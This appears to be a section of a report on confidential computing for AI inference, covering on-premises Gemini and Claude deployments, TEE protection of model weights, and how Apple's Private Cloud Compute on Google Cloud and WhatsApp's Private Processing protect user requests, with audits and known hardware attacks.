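Google and NVIDIA announced in 2025 that Gemini would run in customers' own data centres on Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode. IT-Online reported at the time that this would protect model owners as well as prompts. Buck, writing for NVIDIA in *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI*, said the service was in preview in April 2026 and promised that operators could not see prompts or fine-tuning data, but did not mention the weights. These announcements show that Google was willing to put Gemini on customers' premises, but they are weak evidence that Google relies on attested key release to protect the model.

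In 2025 Anthropic described its loader as early work and said it was too soon to forecast specific products. It has since moved to deployment, but with a different kind of protection. On 2 December 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) began offering Claude inside customers' data centres (Wheatley, *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, 2026). The Turkish bank Akbank is an early user. OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way (Business Quarter, *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities*, 2026).

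Customers supply the building, power and network, and AWS installs and runs the servers. Prompts and answers stay on site, while AWS manages and updates the system from outside, according to HeadTopics' *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始、自社のデータセンター内で最先端AIを実行可能に* (2026). AWS credits the protection to Nitro, its own hardware and firmware, designed to keep everyone out, including AWS staff. Anthropic therefore depends on AWS alone for the hardware, its operation and the isolation. Because the servers are in the customer's building, the security of the weights also depends on how well the hardware withstands someone who opens a rack.

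Cohere runs its own models and several open ones on confidential VMs with attested NVIDIA GPUs. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) dates the announcement of this service to September 2026. Cohere's *Security Model* is more specific than the Google and AWS announcements about which hardware, firmware and software customers have to trust, and it doesn't require them to trust Cohere itself. Its guarantees cover prompts and answers but not model weights.

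The tools for key release are further along than their documented use by large developers. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, announced that Google Cloud customers could have Intel's verification service check a confidential environment before it receives keys, so they don't have to rely on Google to verify its own machines. In October, Fortanix (2026) announced a similar product for confidential containers and listed the speech companies Eleven Labs and Deepgram as supporters, though this doesn't show that either has deployed a model with the product.

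### TEEs in plans to secure weights

A 2024 report on model weights by the research organisation RAND defines five security levels. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing, when available, for the top two levels, which are meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable states. The recommendation requires that the TEE resist physical attacks, that the key be generated inside the TEE and never leave it, and that auditors approve the code in advance. Intel's and AMD's current server TEEs do not meet the requirement on physical attacks.

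Key release also protects only the encrypted copy of a model. If the developer trained the model on ordinary servers, plaintext weights may remain there, and a thief could steal those without attacking the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the plaintext copies or, for the most dangerous models, training inside a TEE so that even the developer never has direct access to the weights.

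Anthropic calls confidential inference "one component" of its effort to secure its weights, but that statement of intent included no deadline or commitment to use attested hardware. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives a probability of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. Such a service would decrypt the weights only inside the same protected boundary as users' requests, so a thief would have to defeat the protections that guard both.

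## Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is Apple's service for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac to handle alone. It is designed mainly to protect those requests, which can contain emails, photos and messages. When Apple introduced PCC in 2024, it ran only on servers with Apple's own chips. In June 2026 Apple extended it to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the new hardware as Intel CPUs with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan chip. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, identify the GPUs as Blackwell and explain that Titan helps ensure that a server starts with its firmware intact.

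Only one of the five models in Apple's current family, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on Google Cloud. It is the most capable of the five and handles complex reasoning and tasks in which the model operates other software. The other four run on Apple's chips, two on users' devices and two on PCC servers.

MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) reports that Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud because it wanted NVIDIA's latest chips. In InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time*, the systems architect Jonathan Sandhu argues instead that Apple depended on Google, which had helped to build the models, and then had to engineer a way to keep its privacy promises.

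### Five requirements

Apple says that PCC on Google Cloud has to meet the same five requirements that its *Private Cloud Compute* defined in 2024. TEE hardware helps meet four of them but is not enough on its own to meet any.

| Requirement | In plain words | What the hardware provides | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | Use the data only to answer the request, then keep no trace of it | Stops the host from copying data during processing | Software that deletes the data and never logs it |
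| Enforceable guarantees | Technical barriers enforce the rules, not company policy | Isolation, and proof of which code started | Keeping load balancers and other helpers from ever holding a decryption key |
| No privileged runtime access | Staff have no way in, even during an outage | Keeps the host's administrators out of the VM | Leaving remote logins and debugging tools out of the VM |
| Non-targetability | An attacker cannot single out one person's requests | Nothing | Anonymous requests and a choice of servers that ignores who is asking |
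| Verifiable transparency | Outsiders can inspect the software and confirm that it is what runs | Signed measurements | Publishing the software, and phones that refuse anything unpublished |

A confidential VM gives the same protection to a program that saves every prompt as to one that deletes them. The phone can't determine whether an attested program is safe, so researchers have to be able to inspect it first.

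### One request from an iPhone

Apple described most of this path in 2024 for its own servers. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that the service still uses anonymous credentials, third-party relays and checks against the public log.

1. **Permission.** For some features, the phone asks the user before it sends data to Google Cloud. 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (2026) found this prompt in apps for iOS 26 and in the iOS 27 beta.
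2. **Anonymity.** The phone connects through a relay that another company operates, which hides its internet address from Apple. It presents a single-use credential based on a blind signature, a method of signing something without seeing it. PCC can tell that the credential is genuine but not whose it is.
3. **Choice of servers.** A load balancer offers the phone a small group of servers that are likely to be free. It doesn't know who is asking, so it cannot steer a particular person to a particular machine.
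4. **Check.** The phone compares the servers' attested measurements with a public log of the software that Apple has released. It rejects any server whose measurements do not match.
5. **Encryption.** The phone encrypts the request with a new key, then encrypts that key with the public keys of the servers that passed. The relay and the load balancer can't read the request.
6. **Processing.** On Google Cloud, a separate confidential VM with no outside inputs holds the servers' attested keys. A dedicated process reads the incoming data of each request, and the model then computes the answer.
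7. **Deletion.** The phone receives the answer in encrypted form, and the server deletes the request.

On Apple's own servers, the Secure Enclave, a security processor, protects the keys for decrypting requests and never releases them. Google's servers have no Secure Enclave, and the separate VM appears to take over this role. It offers weaker protection against someone with physical access, because TDX does not withstand interposers.

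### If one server is compromised

Apple's 2024 threat model includes a skilled attacker with physical access to a server, while Intel's and AMD's do not. Apple tries to make such attacks expensive and to limit what an attacker gains from them. It calls the second goal target diffusion.

Suppose that the fleet has 10,000 servers, that a phone encrypts each request for 20 of them, and that an attacker controls $c$ servers. (These numbers are invented.) The chance that the attacker can decrypt one particular request is at most

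$$1-\left(1-\frac{c}{10{,}000}\right)^{20}.$$

An attacker who compromises one server has a 0.2% chance of being able to decrypt a given request. An even chance would take about 340 servers, which would be hard to hide. Over time, though, the attacker could still decrypt some requests. If someone sends 500 requests, the chance that a single compromised server could decrypt at least one is up to 63%. Target diffusion stops an attacker from choosing the victim, but it can't guarantee that a user's requests will never be read.

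### What Apple added to confidential computing

A confidential VM is usually meant to remove the host's software from the trusted computing base. Apple still includes that software, from the firmware to the hypervisor, and applies its rules on publication and administrator access to all of it. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla say that Apple and Google built an open-source host stack so that outsiders can inspect it.

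Attesting the host helps because TDX does not hide everything from a hostile hypervisor. TDXRay, for example, recovered prompts by tracking which memory a trust domain used. An attacker has to control the host to run such a tool, and attestation makes it harder to do so unnoticed. However, attesting the host also increases the amount of code that has to be free of serious bugs.

| Safeguard | Attack it answers | What could still succeed |
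|---|---|---|
| Append-only ledger of all Google hardware in the fleet | Tampering in the supply chain; reports from a machine somewhere else | An interposer fitted to a listed server |
| Attestation from two independent vendors for critical components | Stolen keys or a flaw at one vendor | An attacker who defeats both |
| Published host software without administrator access | A hostile hypervisor, including its side channels | A bug in the published software |
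| Published programs and a public log | Apple, or an intruder at Apple, quietly releasing software that keeps data | A flaw that no researcher notices |
| A separate process for reading requests, and inference software that restarts often | A malicious request that exploits a bug | Theft of data before the next restart |
| Keys in a separate confidential VM | An intruder in the inference software who wants to decrypt other requests | A physical attack on that VM's memory |

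The ledger limits the damage from signing keys stolen through an attack like TEE.fail. If the verifier checks each report against the ledger, it should reject any report forged for an unlisted machine.

An interposer on a listed server is harder to guard against. Host attestation could still expose the altered host software that TEE.fail and DDRop rely on, even when Intel's own report is false. Apple hasn't said which two vendors vouch for each component, so it's unclear how much host attestation would help. For its own servers, Apple photographs the components in high resolution, seals each machine and activates a tamper switch. Its announcement doesn't mention seals or switches for Google's machines.

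Google's position is the least settled part of the design. It owns the buildings and makes Titan, one of the roots of trust. A single dishonest technician would have to get past both Titan and Intel's protections, but the company itself has much more access. Sandhu asks what would happen if a government could order Google, but not Apple, to hand over data. Google could not comply by installing different software, because phones accept only software that Apple has approved. It would have to attack the hardware, and target diffusion would make it hard to aim that attack at one person. These defences are good against a narrow order but would do less against one that covered a large part of the fleet.

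Under its 2024 policy, Apple records the measurements of each release in the log but has up to 90 days to publish the software itself. A bad release could therefore serve users for weeks before outsiders could examine it, although Apple could not later remove its entry from the log undetected. Apple publishes all of the compiled programs but only some of the source code, which slows inspection.

### The service since June

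At the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) on 24 June, Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, gave a keynote on PCC. Converge Digest reports that he ranked cloud AI services on four levels:

- **Level 0** relies on the provider's policies.
- **Level 1** adds a sealed environment that outsiders can audit, a measured startup and tamper-resistant logs.
- **Level 2** adds verifiable transparency, anonymous users and non-targetability.
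- **Level 3** adds defences against advanced side channels and tampering in the hardware supply chain.

Apple wrote this scale, and its top level closely matches what Apple had just announced. The scale is still useful for comparing services, because an operator can turn on confidential mode and still reach only the lower levels.

Apple also promised an updated security guide and details of a research programme for later in 2026. The guide had apparently not appeared by early December. It should explain how the two roots of trust work together, which matters for judging how well the design resists interposer attacks. Researchers are due to get tools for testing the Google Cloud version and access to live servers in a research mode.

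Apple said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. By early July, 9to5Mac had found the Google Cloud prompt in released versions of Apple's iWork apps as well as in test software. Some ordinary users may therefore have sent data before every protection was in place.

Apple released its new assistant, Siri AI, more widely in September with iOS 27. SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?* describes a waiting list and notes that users can export a report of the requests their phone has sent to PCC. According to Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026), the beta began in English and gained five languages in October. Siri overall handles more than 2.5 billion requests a day, but Apple hasn't said how many reach PCC or Google's servers. Apple left EU iPhone and iPad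 users out of the launch and blamed the EU's competition rules (Apple, 2026).

The most serious outside finding concerns PCC software that runs on Apple's own operating system. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), by a researcher at the security company Sentry, describes a flaw in the program that sets up a server at startup. The program trusted the files it downloaded and ran with full privileges before the services that enforce PCC's rules had started. An attacker who controlled a server's configuration could write their own files and send the server's operating data, including data about inference, to an outside machine. The researcher received a $150,000 award.

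The attack broke the rule that only approved records leave a server. The researcher found the flaw using the virtual copy of a PCC server that Apple provides for testing, so the finding also supports Apple's case for publishing its software. The finding gives little information about PCC on Google Cloud, where the hardware and host software are different. An auditor's examination of PCC's provisioning controls, published by Apple (2026), ended in April 2026, before Apple extended PCC to Google Cloud.

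### WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta uses the CPU and GPU TEEs of AMD and NVIDIA for a similar purpose. WhatsApp encrypts messages between users' phones, so Meta's servers normally can't read them, but summarising a long chat takes a larger model than a phone can run. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, describes a service that processes such requests inside confidential VMs. PPC Land reports that WhatsApp's Incognito Chat with Meta's assistant also uses this service.

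| | PCC on Google Cloud | WhatsApp Private Processing |
|---|---|---|
| CPU protection | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
| GPUs | NVIDIA Blackwell | NVIDIA H100 |
| Who writes the software | Apple | Meta |
| Who runs the servers | Google | Meta |
| Public log of software | Apple publishes it | A third party, currently Cloudflare |
| Hiding users' internet addresses | Third-party relay | Third-party relay |

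The request path is much the same. Phones use anonymous credentials, check attestation against the log and encrypt the request to a server that the load balancer chose without knowing who the user is. Another company, currently Fastly, distributes the public keys for the relay connection, because Meta could otherwise give one person a unique key and recognise that person's traffic.

Meta also guards against a host that reports a false time. Its confidential VMs work out the date from an authenticated time source and an AMD counter that the hypervisor cannot influence, so they can reject expired software.

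Meta's description of Private Processing would place it at about level 2 on Apple's scale. Meta acknowledges the known limits of its hardware, including that AMD excludes many side channels from its threat model and that the H100 does not encrypt its memory or NVLink traffic. Meta is evaluating Blackwell.

Meta's claims about the host go further than the evidence supports. Its white paper lists Meta and anyone with physical access to the machines among those who must not see the data, but Meta operates the machines, and AMD excludes physical attacks from its threat model. The October edition also describes denial of service as the main attack still open to a malicious hypervisor. By then, researchers had published three attacks, Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus, that each let a malicious host read a SEV-SNP virtual machine's memory. Meta can require patched firmware, but that protects only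 against flaws that AMD has fixed.

Meta commissioned outside reviews before the service's wider use. NCC Group (2025) found no way in the source code to use messages for other purposes. It noted that the guarantees depend mainly on AMD's and NVIDIA's technologies, which have "imperfect track records", and that full transparency would require Meta to open all the code. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from a 12-week review, including eight high-severity ones. One of the 28 was that phones could not be sure an attestation report was recent.

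Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) advises developers to include all critical data in the measurement and never trust anything outside it. The advice applies to Apple, whose startup flaw also came from trusting unchecked input.

Google's own consumer service, Private AI Compute, protects Gemini requests with Google's TPU chips instead of NVIDIA's GPUs. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that the service has so far erased everything after each task, and that Google plans to add an encrypted memory that persists between sessions. Only users' devices would hold the keys, but a server would briefly decrypt the memory to answer a request, so an attack on that server could expose a user's history as well as the current prompt.
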